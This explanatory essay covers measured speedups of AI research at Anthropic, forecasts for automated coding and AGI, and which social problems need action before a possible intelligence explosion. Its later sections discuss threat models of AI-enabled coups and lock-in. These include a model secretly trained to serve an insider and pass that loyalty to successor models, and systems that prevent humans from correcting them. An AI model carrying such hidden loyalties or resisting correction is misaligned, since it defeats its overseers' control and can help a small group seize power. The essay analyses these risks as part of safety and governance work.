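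A line of code in 2026 may be worth less than one in 2023. In METR's early-2025 trial, developers who were allowed to use AI wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines for the tasks they finished. Correcting for a middling value of 1.83 lowers Kwa's estimate to about 2. People also write code they would not have bothered with before, such as a web page for watching their agents run, and some write code because it has become fun. If AI-written code is 1.5 times as long as it needs to be, and half of what remains after removing the excess is worthless, then useful code has risen 2.7-fold and research output only 1.6-fold. Kwa settled on about 2.5, though some of his colleagues at METR disagree.

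These figures are easy to confuse because they all describe how much AI speeds up Anthropic.

| Speedup | What gets faster | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| About 12 times | Employees' own work, in their own opinion | Emoji polls, October 2026 |
| About 10 times | Research labour of every kind | Cotra's inference, November 2026 |
| 8 times | Code merged per person per day | Anthropic, second quarter of 2026 |
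| About 2.5 times | A researcher's output, from coding help alone | Kwa's estimate for the same quarter |
| About 2 times | Improvement of models on well-specified tasks | METR's assessment, October 2026 |

The gap between Kwa's estimate of 2.5 and Cotra's of 10 needs explaining. Better models arrived between the two estimates, and Kwa deliberately counted only AI's help with code. Even so, by his formula, a tenfold speedup from coding alone would require a hundred times as much useful code. For Cotra to be right, AI must also be making researchers much faster at choosing experiments and interpreting results. If it isn't, either AI caused less of the doubling than METR thinks, or labour counts for more than half of research.

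### Longer tasks and harder measurement

METR's own tests are least able to measure whether AI is good at that other work. The organisation is best known for its "time horizon". It times skilled people on a set of tasks, gives the same tasks to a model, and finds the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. A model with a five-hour horizon has even odds of completing a task that would take a skilled person five hours, though the model may finish in minutes.

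Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in early 2025, had a time horizon of about 50 minutes. By the start of 2026 the record was about five hours, and Cotra predicted it would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. Within weeks, Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). But the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, which is too wide to distinguish reliably between a model that can do most of a day's work and one that can do more than a week's.

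The interval was so wide because Opus 4.6 could do nearly everything in the test. METR needs many tasks that a model fails to find the point where the model fails half the time. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* counts 170 tasks in the earlier suite, of which 66 took a person 30 seconds or less and only seven were complex AI research tasks of eight hours or more. Longer tasks are expensive to add because somebody has to pay an expert for days or weeks to time each one. For many of the long tasks, METR had guessed the human time instead of measuring it.

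In November, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated its earlier results with much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that scores on tasks a computer can check are still rising exponentially. Models did worse on tasks that require judgement. METR asked them to design new tests of AI, as its own researchers do, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

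Performance on open-ended tasks is hard to measure. A program can test code written by a model thousands of times, but a person has to read and judge a proposed research plan, and two experts may disagree about its quality. As models improve, more of the tasks that matter are open-ended.

Data from inside companies suggest a large gap between the horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores and those measured on real research tasks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared the two using figures that OpenAI and Google have published on their own research tasks and a stricter standard of 80% success. For the same models, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's real ones and 41 times as long as Google's. By September, the extrapolation for the best available model had reached 26.7 hours, while OpenAI's central estimate was about 12 minutes. Naam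 also found that the gap was widening.

This is good evidence against reading a 27-hour horizon as "AI can do three days of a researcher's work unaided". It is weaker evidence about METR's doubling. A researcher who delegates many 12-minute jobs could still get much more done. Naam also had almost no data from Anthropic, which may be ahead. Some of the real tasks may have been impossible for anyone, which would make the models look worse than they are. He wants Anthropic to publish the kind of data OpenAI has published. Until it does, the measured acceleration and weaknesses will come mostly from different companies.

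The index behind METR's doubling has a similar weakness. Naam points out that benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks because a computer has to be able to mark the answers, and real work is messier. Bot Mutiny reports that METR itself is uncertain about the link between its figures and broader real-world ability.

A company could therefore double its rate of progress on such an index without doubling its rate of progress in research. Weak judgement could also be especially harmful once AI does most of the research, because an AI left to choose between two results might pick the worse one and build on it.

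### Anthropic's "dramatic acceleration" threshold

Anthropic has tied a safety commitment to these measurements. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, which Anthropic describes as a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, includes a threshold for dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. As Cotra summarises the version in force since July 2026, Anthropic meets the threshold when two conditions hold:

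- It observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to the research.
- The increase is plausibly due to AI automating research, and not to faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

In April the company said it was "well short" of such a doubling. In August its public risk report put the speedup from AI at less than twofold. In a private version of the report, the company gave a central estimate of slightly under two but conceded that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall", as Brinsa reports. METR calculated that one of the company's indicators implied a speedup of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

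In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Cotra concluded from the November assessment that Anthropic had crossed the dramatic-acceleration line.

Four days later Anthropic partly agreed. It had told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and on 10 November it amended this to say that it had met it. Its reasons were the models it expected to build next and how fast the company was advancing as a whole, not anything it had seen in the models it already had. The day before, Anthropic had published a document on Claude Mythos 5.2 saying that this model did not meet the threshold, though the company was uncertain. Zinner (2026) explains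 in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about where the research is heading.

Nobody now disputes that the threshold applies, only whether Anthropic had already reached it with the models it was using. METR's figures can't settle that. Its estimate ranges from 1.3 to 3, and no available measurement is precise enough to distinguish 1.9 from 2.1, a difference that decides whether the commitment applies. METR also compares the past year with an average period, while the policy refers to the *fastest* sustained rate, which would make the ratio lower. If AI causes 80% of the increase, its own contribution is also below a doubling, although the policy may not require AI to account for all of the increase.

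### How strongly a doubling points to an explosion

Doubling the pace of progress falls well short of an intelligence explosion. Fitting ten years of progress into one would require five times that doubled pace. Cotra calculates that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds, but whether it will is disputed.

Tom Davidson, who built Forethought's simulations of a software explosion, considers the doubling strong evidence that companies will soon fully automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress will keep accelerating after that. In *Updates from METR report* (2026), he divides the feedback loop into three links and considers what the assessment shows about each.

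The link from better models to more research labour is much stronger than he had thought, since a moderate rise in the index brought a large rise in useful work. The link from labour to total research effort also looks stronger. Progress doubled even though computing power grew no faster than before, which counts against the view that extra researchers achieve almost nothing without extra chips, and Whitfill and Wu's second model implied something close to that view. A shortage of chips could still slow research once it reaches three or four times the old pace. Anthropic might also have moved chips from other uses into experiments, and METR did not verify how the company allocated them.

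In Davidson's last link, research effort leads back to better models. Some recent progress came more easily than expected, for example from reinforcement learning, so this link may be a little stronger too. But if AI caused less of the speedup, easier discoveries must have caused more of it, and a run of easy discoveries can end.

None of this establishes that the returns to research effort, r, are above 1. METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year (Lorica 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*), but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that finding. The index shows faster progress since October 2025, but one year of scores is too little to show whether the pace rose once and stayed there or is still rising. Only a pace that is still rising would suggest that an explosion has begun.

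Another year of the same measurements would help to tell these apart. If Anthropic reached four times its old pace while its supply of chips grew as before, the case for a hard takeoff would be much stronger. If it stayed at twice its old pace while AI took over more of the work, that would suggest that discoveries were getting harder about as fast as AI was getting better at making them. But waiting for the results would be risky for the statistician, because in the first case the takeoff might be over before METR published them. Even in the second case, faster progress would leave her less time. Davidson expects full automation to make progress two to three times as fast even without further acceleration, and he doubts that society could cope with that.

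## How much time remains according to the forecasts

Forecasts for the full automation of AI research and for similar milestones run from early 2027 to the next century. They vary partly because forecasters disagree and partly because they are predicting different things. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, explains its methods in the most detail, and it announced new dates in April, August and November 2026.

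### Extrapolating task length

Some forecasters pick a milestone, find a measurable quantity that rises on the way to it, and guess how high it has to go. *Timelines Forecast*, published with the AI 2027 scenario in April 2025, used the milestone of a "superhuman coder", an AI that could do any coding task a company's best engineer can do, much faster and more cheaply. One of its two methods extended METR's trend in the length of tasks that AI can complete. The other estimated when AI would reach the top score on a set of AI research tasks, then added time for the gap between that test and real work.

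The model's date was December 2028, but Lifland chose 2030 as his own median to allow for mistakes he hadn't thought of. In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced the model with one that put full coding automation three to five years later, largely because the team now expected AI to help less before that point.

The milestone in the new model is the "automated coder", which arrives when the leading company would rather dismiss all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) moved its forecast date earlier again in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*. Kokotajlo's median went from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Kokotajlo now thought the length of tasks AI can complete was doubling every 4 months instead of every 5.5. He also now thought an automated coder would need to succeed 80% of the time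 on tasks that take a skilled person one year, rather than three.

In April, the longest tasks that AI could do with 80% success took people about an hour and a half. If a working year is 2,000 hours, that length must double 10.4 times to reach a year. At a steady four months per doubling, AI would get there around autumn 2029. To get there by mid-2028, Kokotajlo's date, the doublings would have to average about two and a half months, so that date makes sense only if the doubling time keeps getting shorter.

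In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) admitted in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that this method had "huge weaknesses". Nobody knows what task length corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite length does. People also disagree strongly about how much the doublings in task length will speed up, which can change the forecast date enormously.

### Extrapolating uplift

In August the team gave most weight to a different quantity, coding uplift, which is the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies. An uplift of 1 means no help at all, so the team extrapolates uplift minus 1. Kokotajlo's central guesses were that uplift was 2, that uplift minus 1 was doubling every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. Uplift minus 1 therefore has to grow from 1 to 19:

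**log₂(19 ÷ 1) × 5 months ≈ 21 months**

Counting from mid-August 2026, that gives May 2028. The full model also accounts for changes in computing power and staff, and for AI speeding up its own development.

An uplift target of 20 is easier to defend than a task length of one year, but the starting point is uncertain. METR's second developer trial measured an uplift of only 1.04 to 1.2, which is probably an underestimate. In an April survey, Anthropic's employees estimated an average uplift of 4, up from 1.25 seven months earlier. That rise implies a doubling time of only about two months. Kokotajlo chose five months, partly because researchers he respects thought growth was slower.

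A third method extrapolates the revenue of the leading AI company, which has grown tenfold for every 15-point rise in the Epoch Capabilities Index. All three methods gave Kokotajlo nearly the same date, which made him somewhat more confident. But he had chosen the inputs for all three, and the team acknowledged that its members might have been subconsciously biased towards confirming their existing beliefs.

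His final median for an automated coder was November 2027. Brendan Halstead's was January 2029 and Lifland's was January 2030. Lifland also gave a 10% chance that it would take until after October 2070. They used the same model and much the same evidence, so they disagreed mostly because they guessed differently about the inputs and trusted the model to different degrees. All three were predicting what would happen if development went as fast as is technically feasible.

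### Grading *AI 2027*

The team can also compare the scenario's dated predictions with events and adjust the remaining dates. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that rate, ten months of the scenario take about fifteen months in reality. By July, newer data had raised the estimate to closer to 75%, and in August the team gave a range of 70% to 90%, depending on which measures it included and how it averaged them.

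The average covers some very different results:

- **Coding tests:** the scenario had models scoring 85% by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, which asks them to fix faults in real software. The best score was 74.5%.
- **Money:** OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. The scenario had a leading company worth $500 billion in June 2025, but OpenAI reached that value in October.
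- **Uplift:** AI's contribution to software research was well behind, mainly because Lifland and Kokotajlo had lowered their estimate of how much it was helping in early 2025.

A company's valuation is a much weaker indicator of automated research than uplift is, so the single percentage is only a rough guide to dates. In the scenario, the transition from automated coding to superintelligence spans 2027. At 65% of the scenario's pace, it would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo also expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, and adjusting for that moved the transition to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. At 75% of the pace, without that adjustment, companies would automate coding in mid-2027.

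### The November revision

Then METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had doubled changed the team's dates far more than any of this had. Lifland and colleagues calculated in November that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of the model had put the chance of such a speedup by November below 4%. The speedup was five months ahead of the scenario, and it is closely related to the uplift that had lagged badly in February.

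The team then forecast the superhuman AI researcher in several ways:

- Extending recent gains in "research taste", the skill of choosing which experiments to run, gave July or September 2027.
- Extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research work AI does gave late 2027.
- Extending the growth in how much uplift each extra point on the capabilities index brings gave July or December 2027.
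- Extending employees' own estimates of how much faster AI makes them gave mid-2028.
- Running the full model many times and keeping only the runs with a 1.7-fold speedup in November 2026 gave a median of February 2027.

All team members concluded that a superhuman AI researcher will likely arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. They gave a 35–65% chance that AI that outperforms top human experts will arrive before 2028. This was a very large change for Lifland, who in August had not expected even automated coding until 2030.

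The February 2027 date is the least convincing. With Kokotajlo's August inputs, fewer than one run in 25 had reached such a speedup by November, so the method keeps a small and unusual set of runs. If METR's doubling is too high, as METR thought possible, the method keeps the wrong runs. When the team also required the speedup to have been only 1.2 in May, the dates moved later. The team investigated why its model had missed the acceleration but reached no firm conclusion, which is a weakness in a forecast that relies partly on the same model.

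Mowshowitz agrees with the direction of the change but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. If nobody slows down, he would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He also asks why people needed METR to tell them what Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying for months.

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, makes a more basic objection. METR measured how fast AI is taking over AI research, but people who expect superintelligence to take a long time mostly doubt that automated research would quickly lead to it, because an automated researcher might still lack data from other fields. Tadepalli argues that METR's report contains no evidence on this later step, so it should not change their minds about it. This objection weakens the 35–65% forecast more than the one for automated research.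 He also suspects that extra chips for experiments caused part of the acceleration.

### Panels, surveys and prediction platforms

Larger groups of experts give much later dates. For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed members of a standing panel between 20 April and 11 May. The panel includes AI scientists, economists and "superforecasters", people with excellent records of predicting world events. The institute's demanding definition of AGI requires a commercial system to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful tasks, for at most five times the cost of human labour.

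The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming that happens, the median expert put the chance at 25% by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters put the 50% date at 2047. These dates leave out the 20% chance that AGI does not arrive this century. Multiplying the experts' figures by 80% to include it gives roughly a 20% chance by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so the expert panel's even-odds date is between 2050 and 2065.

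*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, covers the large surveys of AI researchers. In 2023, respondents gave even odds that unaided machines would outperform people at every task by 2047. A year earlier, the median date had been 2060.

Forecasts from prediction platforms and smaller groups are closer to the AI Futures Project's. According to the Longterm Wiki, forecasters on the platform Metaculus gave AGI a 25% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2031. This figure is second-hand and dates from about April 2026, so it deserves less weight than the others. Croxton (2026) reports in *‘I was seriously wrong’* that the forecasting group Sentinel has moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028. Erdil still expects full automation to take until about 2040.

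The table groups the forecasts by milestone, because a date for one milestone cannot contradict a date for another.

| Milestone | Forecaster | Date of forecast | Median | Range or other odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated coder | Kokotajlo | August 2026 | November 2027 | 10% by January 2027, 90% by April 2030 |
| Automated coder | Halstead | August 2026 | January 2029 | 10% by January 2027, 90% by January 2050 |
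| Automated coder | Lifland | August 2026 | January 2030 | 10% by June 2027, 90% by October 2070 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | During 2027 | Methods give February 2027 to mid-2028 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | Mowshowitz | November 2026 | After 2027 | Surprised if nothing is close by the end of 2028 |
| Top-expert-dominating AI | Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Around the end of 2027 | 35–65% before 2028 |
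| Superhuman AI | Sentinel, in Croxton | November 2026 | About 2028 | Previously 2031 |
| AGI | Metaculus, in the Longterm Wiki | About April 2026 | 2031 | 25% by 2027 |
| Full automation | Erdil | 2026 | About 2040 | 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 |
| AGI, if it comes before 2100 | Experts, Forecasting Research Institute | April–May 2026 | 2050 | 25% by 2039, 75% by 2065 |
| AI better than people at every task | AI researchers, in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* | 2023 | 2047 | 10% by 2027 |

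### Whose forecasts have done best

*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares forecasts with 18 months of results. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, while company leaders slightly overestimated it. It would have been fairly accurate to assume that whatever those leaders promised in six months would take six to 18 months.

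The forecasts were furthest off in mathematics. In December 2024, the median forecast among more than 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would solve a problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems around 2054. OpenAI published an AI's solution to one of the prize problems, Navier–Stokes, in September 2026. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that its median expert gave a 60% chance of AI solving one, or substantially helping to, by 2040. Few people who give that forecast expect a solution the following year. Todd had given a solution a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

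The panel also underestimated how quickly task length would increase. In the spring survey, the median expert predicted that by the end of 2026 AI would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of up to 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, METR had already reported a model at 3 hours and 6 minutes.

This record is a good reason to move the panel's dates earlier, though perhaps not by decades. Most of the misses concern tests a computer can mark, while the panel's definition of AGI covers all professional work. Todd notes that most forecasters correctly expected little effect on employment or economic output so far. Eighteen months is also a short period over which to judge forecasts for 2050.

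### Why the dates differ and keep moving

Differing definitions account for a large part of the spread. In the 2023 survey, researchers gave a 50% chance that AI could do every *task* better than people by 2047, but did not give the same chance that every *occupation* could be fully automated until 2116. An occupation is largely a collection of tasks, so the 69-year gap suggests that many respondents were reacting to the wording. Mowshowitz points out that people also use "timelines" to mean the date when a system exists, the date when it changes the physical world, or the date after which people can no longer change course. If a company built a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 and kept it to itself, the system would not meet the Forecasting Research Institute's definition, which requires a commercial product.

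A shortage of data also makes forecasting difficult. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, says that METR originally estimated that task length doubled every seven months. METR had noticed signs of a faster trend since 2024, but only six models supported it. More models later confirmed that the doubling time had fallen to about three and a half months, which raises annual growth from about 3.3 times to about 10 times. In early 2025, Todd couldn't tell which trend would last, so he often forecast growth halfway between the two, which proved too slow.

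Forecasters also rely on the same evidence. Several well-known people changed their predicted dates within weeks of METR's report, so treating their forecasts as independent would count the report several times. Most of the AI Futures Project's November methods likewise depend on data from Anthropic, and if that company is unusual, those methods could all share the same error.

Forecasts also depend on who takes part. The review of forecasting methods warns that surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about their field. This problem is probably worse in small forecasting groups, because someone who thinks AGI is a century away has little reason to publish a new date every quarter. Even within one panel, people disagree widely. Murphy and colleagues attribute about half of the variation in the panel's forecasts to disagreement between experts and half to each expert's own uncertainty.

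A survey's published median also depends on how analysts process the answers. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, explains that researchers who answer the large AI surveys give only three pairs of years and probabilities for each milestone. Analysts must then use judgement to fit a complete curve to each researcher's three points and to combine hundreds of these curves into one.

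Finally, small changes in the growth rate change the forecast date a lot. Kokotajlo's simple uplift model gives an automated coder in November 2027 if the doubling time is three and a half months, May 2028 if it is five, and February 2029 if it is seven. The starting point matters just as much. If uplift in August was 1.2, as the top of METR's range implies, the date is May 2029, but if it was 4, as Anthropic's staff believed, the date is September 2027. Nobody can yet rule out any of these inputs, which give dates up to twenty months apart.

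Errors grow as forecasts cover longer periods. A commenter on the forum version of *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* quotes a retrospective on Cotra's earlier forecast of AGI. She had predicted the growth in spending and chips quite well, but she relied on one paper about an image-recognition model and assumed that algorithms would improve by 30% a year. The actual figure was about 200%. Over ten years, 30% annual growth compounds to a 14-fold improvement, while 200% compounds to about 59,000-fold.

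### The odds for two, ten and twenty-five years

The dates in the table refer to different milestones, and many of the forecasters share evidence, so averaging the dates would make little sense. The rough ranges below are judgements based on the forecasts and their track records. They assume that no treaty or law holds AI back for years.

| Arrival within | Superhuman AI researcher | AGI |
|---|---|---|
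| 2 years (by the end of 2028) | 25–60% | 15–50% |
| 10 years (by the end of 2036) | 50–90% | 40–85% |
| 25 years (by the end of 2051) | 70–95% | 65–95% |

In the two-year forecast, the top of the first range is lower than the AI Futures Project's view implies because that view depends heavily on one company and one disputed measurement. The bottom is well above zero because even Erdil gives an intelligence explosion a 20% chance by then. AGI gets lower odds because it requires the step from research to nearly all other intellectual work, which Tadepalli doubts.

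The ten-year range is wide because it covers both Erdil, who expects full automation shortly after those ten years, and people who would be astonished if AGI took that long. The low end of the twenty-five-year AGI range is above the expert panel's estimate of about 40%. The panel answered before OpenAI published the Navier–Stokes solution and before METR worked inside Anthropic, and it has predicted slower progress than actually occurred on several questions that now have answers. But the range still leaves a substantial chance, 5% to 35%, that AGI takes more than twenty-five years, which someone who reads only the November forecasts could easily forget.

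If the statistician starts her ten-year hiring project now, the chance that she finishes before AGI arrives is between 15% and 60%. A hard takeoff in the next two years is much less likely than a superhuman AI researcher, because it also requires progress to accelerate sharply afterwards. Davidson and Houlden estimate a chance of about 40% that AI advances by at least three years' worth of progress within four months of AI research being fully automated. If that estimate holds whenever automation comes, the chance that a company automates its research by the end of 2028 and then advances that quickly is about 10–24%. If a shortage of chips would halve Davidson and Houlden's estimate, the range falls to 5–12%.

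## Which problems can wait until after the transition

People could still fix some social problems after a hard takeoff, perhaps more easily than they can now, but they might lose the chance to fix others. Much of the dispute between people who put present injustices first and people who put AI control first is about which problems can wait.

### Three tests for acting early

According to one argument, control of superintelligence is the only problem worth working on before the transition, and the others can wait. If people lose control, the superintelligence will take over and their other preparations will have been useless. If they keep control, they can have it solve their other problems.

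William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse consider this argument in Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) and accept part of it. If AI is about to make drug discovery much faster, someone who searches for new drugs by hand today will help only the patients who need them before then. But they think that many other chances to act will close before a superintelligence is available to help. Their reasoning gives three tests:

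- **Does the chance to act close?** If people could still solve a problem after the transition, they have less reason to hurry.
- **Can work now make a difference?** Advanced nanotechnology would probably arrive late in an intelligence explosion, so MacAskill and Moorhouse see limited value in preparing for it now, beyond having a few people become experts.
- **Could later AI do the work better?** If so, it may soon overtake whatever people achieve now, as in the drug example.

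People can lose the chance to fix a problem because it arrives before the AI that could help with it. For example, AI might learn to mislead whole populations before anyone can use AI to protect them. People can also lose the chance because early rules tend to last. The last major international agreement on outer space stayed almost unchanged for nearly 60 years, and the rules that countries are now settling for autonomous weapons could affect how many armed drones they build later. Some work, such as negotiating a treaty, takes years, and superintelligence might not speed it up much. Elections also come at fixed times. An American president who takes office in January 2029 will normally serve until January 2033, so voters may choose who governs during a takeoff without knowing that one is coming.

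Other opportunities exist only while nobody knows who will win. The United States and China could promise that whichever of them builds superintelligence first will respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. Each might prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's resources to a 20% chance of getting all of them. Once one country has won, it no longer has that reason to share. Similarly, AI researchers could refuse as a group to work for reckless companies, but the threat stops working when a company can replace them with AI.

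The tests measure how much today's work will matter in the long run, but not the harm people suffer in the meantime. If AI-driven drug discovery is ten years away, a drug found without it next year could save patients in the nine years before then. A problem "can wait" if delay would not make it harder to fix, though the delay may still cause serious suffering.

### How AI could make an institution permanent

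Chances to act close most firmly when lock-in fixes an institution or a set of values in place. Regimes have always ended sooner or later because rulers die, their successors want something different, soldiers stop obeying, or a stronger country invades. Holden Karnofsky, who had argued that advanced AI could keep a society stable for billions of years, conceded in *Weak point in “most important century”* that his discussion of this was "pretty hand-wavy". He could point only to some informal notes by the physicist Jess Riedel. Riedel then worked out the mechanism with Lukas Finnveden and Carl Shulman in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022). In outline, it has four parts:

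1. **Storing the values.** The founders of an institution train an AI to share their aims and keep exact copies of it. People reinterpret a written constitution in every generation, but officials could ask the stored AI how the founders' aims apply to a case that the founders never imagined.
2. **Replacing the staff.** AI systems with the same aims run the army, the police and the civil service. They do not grow old, and the institution can check each new system against the stored copies before giving it any power.
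3. **Correcting errors.** The copies sit in many places. If one becomes corrupted, the others outvote and repair it.
4. **Removing rivals.** The institution is strong enough that nobody outside it can overthrow it.

The third part works very well. Suppose that each copy has a 1% chance of becoming corrupted in a year, independently of the others, and that the copies compare themselves once a year. With five copies, the chance that at least three are corrupted in the same year is about one in 100,000. With eleven copies, the chance that a majority is corrupted in the same year is less than one in two billion, and even over a million years it is only about 0.04%. These numbers are invented, and comparing the copies would not reveal a flaw that they all shared from the start. But the example shows why Finnveden and colleagues thought that such an institution could pursue its aims for millions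 of years, and plausibly trillions.

The mechanism works only if the founders can give an AI the aims they choose. Solving the control problem would therefore remove the danger of an uncontrolled AI but make this one possible. The founders need not be tyrants. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine two countries that build a treaty into their automated armies so that neither can break it. The treaty might keep binding them even if both came to regret it.

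Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi argue in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* (2026) that AGI does not promise a truly post-human bureaucracy. If they are right, rulers will still need people, who can refuse orders, and the second part of the mechanism fails. This is a good reason to doubt that anything could last for a trillion years, but the case for acting early requires a much shorter time. A distribution of power that lasted fifty years would outlast the careers of all the applicants the statistician wants to help.

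### How a small group could seize power

Somebody has to gain a dominant position before they can make it permanent. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) point out in *AI-Enabled Coups* that even a dictator needs soldiers to fight, civil servants to carry out orders and workers to keep the economy going. Any of these people can refuse, and AI that could do all their work would remove that protection.

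Suppose a president needs twenty commanders to help shut down the legislature, and each has a 10% chance of refusing. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one refuses is 88%. If twenty copies of one AI hold those posts, they will probably all obey or all refuse. The outcome then depends on how the developers trained the AI, which could make a coup almost impossible or very easy.

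Davidson and colleagues describe three ways in which AI could help a small group:

- **Open loyalty to a leader:** a head of state or a chief executive replaces staff with AI that follows that person's orders, lawful or not.
- **Secret loyalty:** someone inside an AI company trains a model to serve them while appearing to serve everyone. The model may then help to build its successors and pass the loyalty on.
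- **Exclusive access:** a few people control AI that is far better than anyone else's at planning, persuasion, hacking or designing weapons.

Developers can train AI to refuse to help with a coup, outside auditors can look for hidden loyalties, and companies can share their strongest systems with several independent bodies, such as courts and legislatures. All three safeguards need work before the AI is in place, because afterwards the people who benefit from the lack of them could block them.

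The usual objection is that no group would stay ahead for long. *How should we update on AI-enabled coups post-Mythos*, a 2026 forum post about Anthropic's hacking-capable model, predicts that other companies will catch up quickly because AI capabilities have always spread fast. Chan and colleagues agree that this spread could help preserve checks on power, and add that AI could make the world more stable if it improved defence more than attack. But the post also argues that when these capabilities spread, fewer people are needed to cause serious political disruption. Rivals also might not catch up in time in a hard takeoff. If research ran ten times as fast, a three-month lead would be worth two and a half years of progress at today's pace.

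MacAskill and Moorhouse think people could use AI to seize power before AI could seize power for itself, because seizing power is easier for an AI with powerful human allies than for one acting alone. If so, preventing coups is at least as urgent as keeping control of superintelligence, and a company that worked only on control might not address the risk of coups in time.

### Six problems compared

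The table applies the three tests to six problems. Four are the social problems that recur in this debate, and two come from advanced AI itself. The table uses ownership of AI to represent concentrated power, which is one of the four social problems.

| Problem | Does the chance to act close? | Can work now make a difference? | Could later AI do it better? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A biased hiring model | Rarely, as long as courts and regulators still work | Yes, for people who are applying now | Probably, because it could test and replace models cheaply |
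| Job loss | Partly, because strikes lose their force when employers no longer need workers | Yes, if legislators pass income support that rises automatically | It could design the support, but somebody has to make the government pay |
| Mass surveillance | Yes, once a government can silence the people who would end it | Yes, through legal limits and independent courts | Perhaps, by detecting threats while revealing less about everyone else |
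| Concentrated ownership of AI | Yes, once the owners can block taxes and competition law | Yes, especially before anyone knows who will win | Only if the owners allow it |
| Whose values guide AI | Yes, if early systems train or approve later ones | Yes, because companies are already writing the rules | It could advise, but its advice would reflect the values it already had |
| Loss of human control | Yes, once a system can prevent people from correcting it | Partly, because methods for today's models may fail on stronger ones | Only if people can trust the AI that helps |

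Surveillance is harder to judge than it appears in the table. AI that can analyze vast amounts of video and messages, or detect lies reliably, would help an authoritarian government find its critics. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that it could also help find people planning a coup or a bioweapon attack, so a total ban could make other dangers worse. The urgent task is to decide who may use surveillance and who can stop them, while courts and journalists can still object.

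Even if everyone obeys the law, the ownership of AI could become hard to reverse. A company with a temporary lead might buy up rare minerals and sites for power stations before others understood their value, file huge numbers of patents, and lobby for rules that shut out competitors. A government can undo all of this as long as it is stronger than the company. Waiting until the company had a superintelligence and the government did not would be risky.

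Companies already have to choose AI's values in some detail. For example, an AI might have instructions to obey both the American president and the Constitution, and then receive an order from the president that seems to violate the Constitution. Its developers have to decide how sure it must be of the violation before it refuses. Leaving this unspecified is also a choice, because the AI will still either obey or refuse. Such a rule is easy to change today, but it could be much harder to change once governments rely on it or an AI that follows it has trained the next ten models.

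### Why a biased model is easier to replace than a lost vote

An employer can replace a biased hiring model in an afternoon, and the model may soon be obsolete anyway. If the employer has kept its records, it can run the old applications through a better system to find the people it wrongly rejected, and a court can then award them compensation. They can't get back the years they spent out of work, and families who lost income may pass the disadvantage on to their children, but a biased model usually leaves its victims able to challenge it.

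Exclusion from power takes away people's means of correcting it later. People who want to correct an injustice can vote, strike, sue, publish what they know or take their labour elsewhere. These methods work only because someone else depends on those people or has to answer to them. If an AI-run state needs neither workers nor soldiers, and its rulers no longer face elections, its people may have no way to make those rulers respond, however strong their case.

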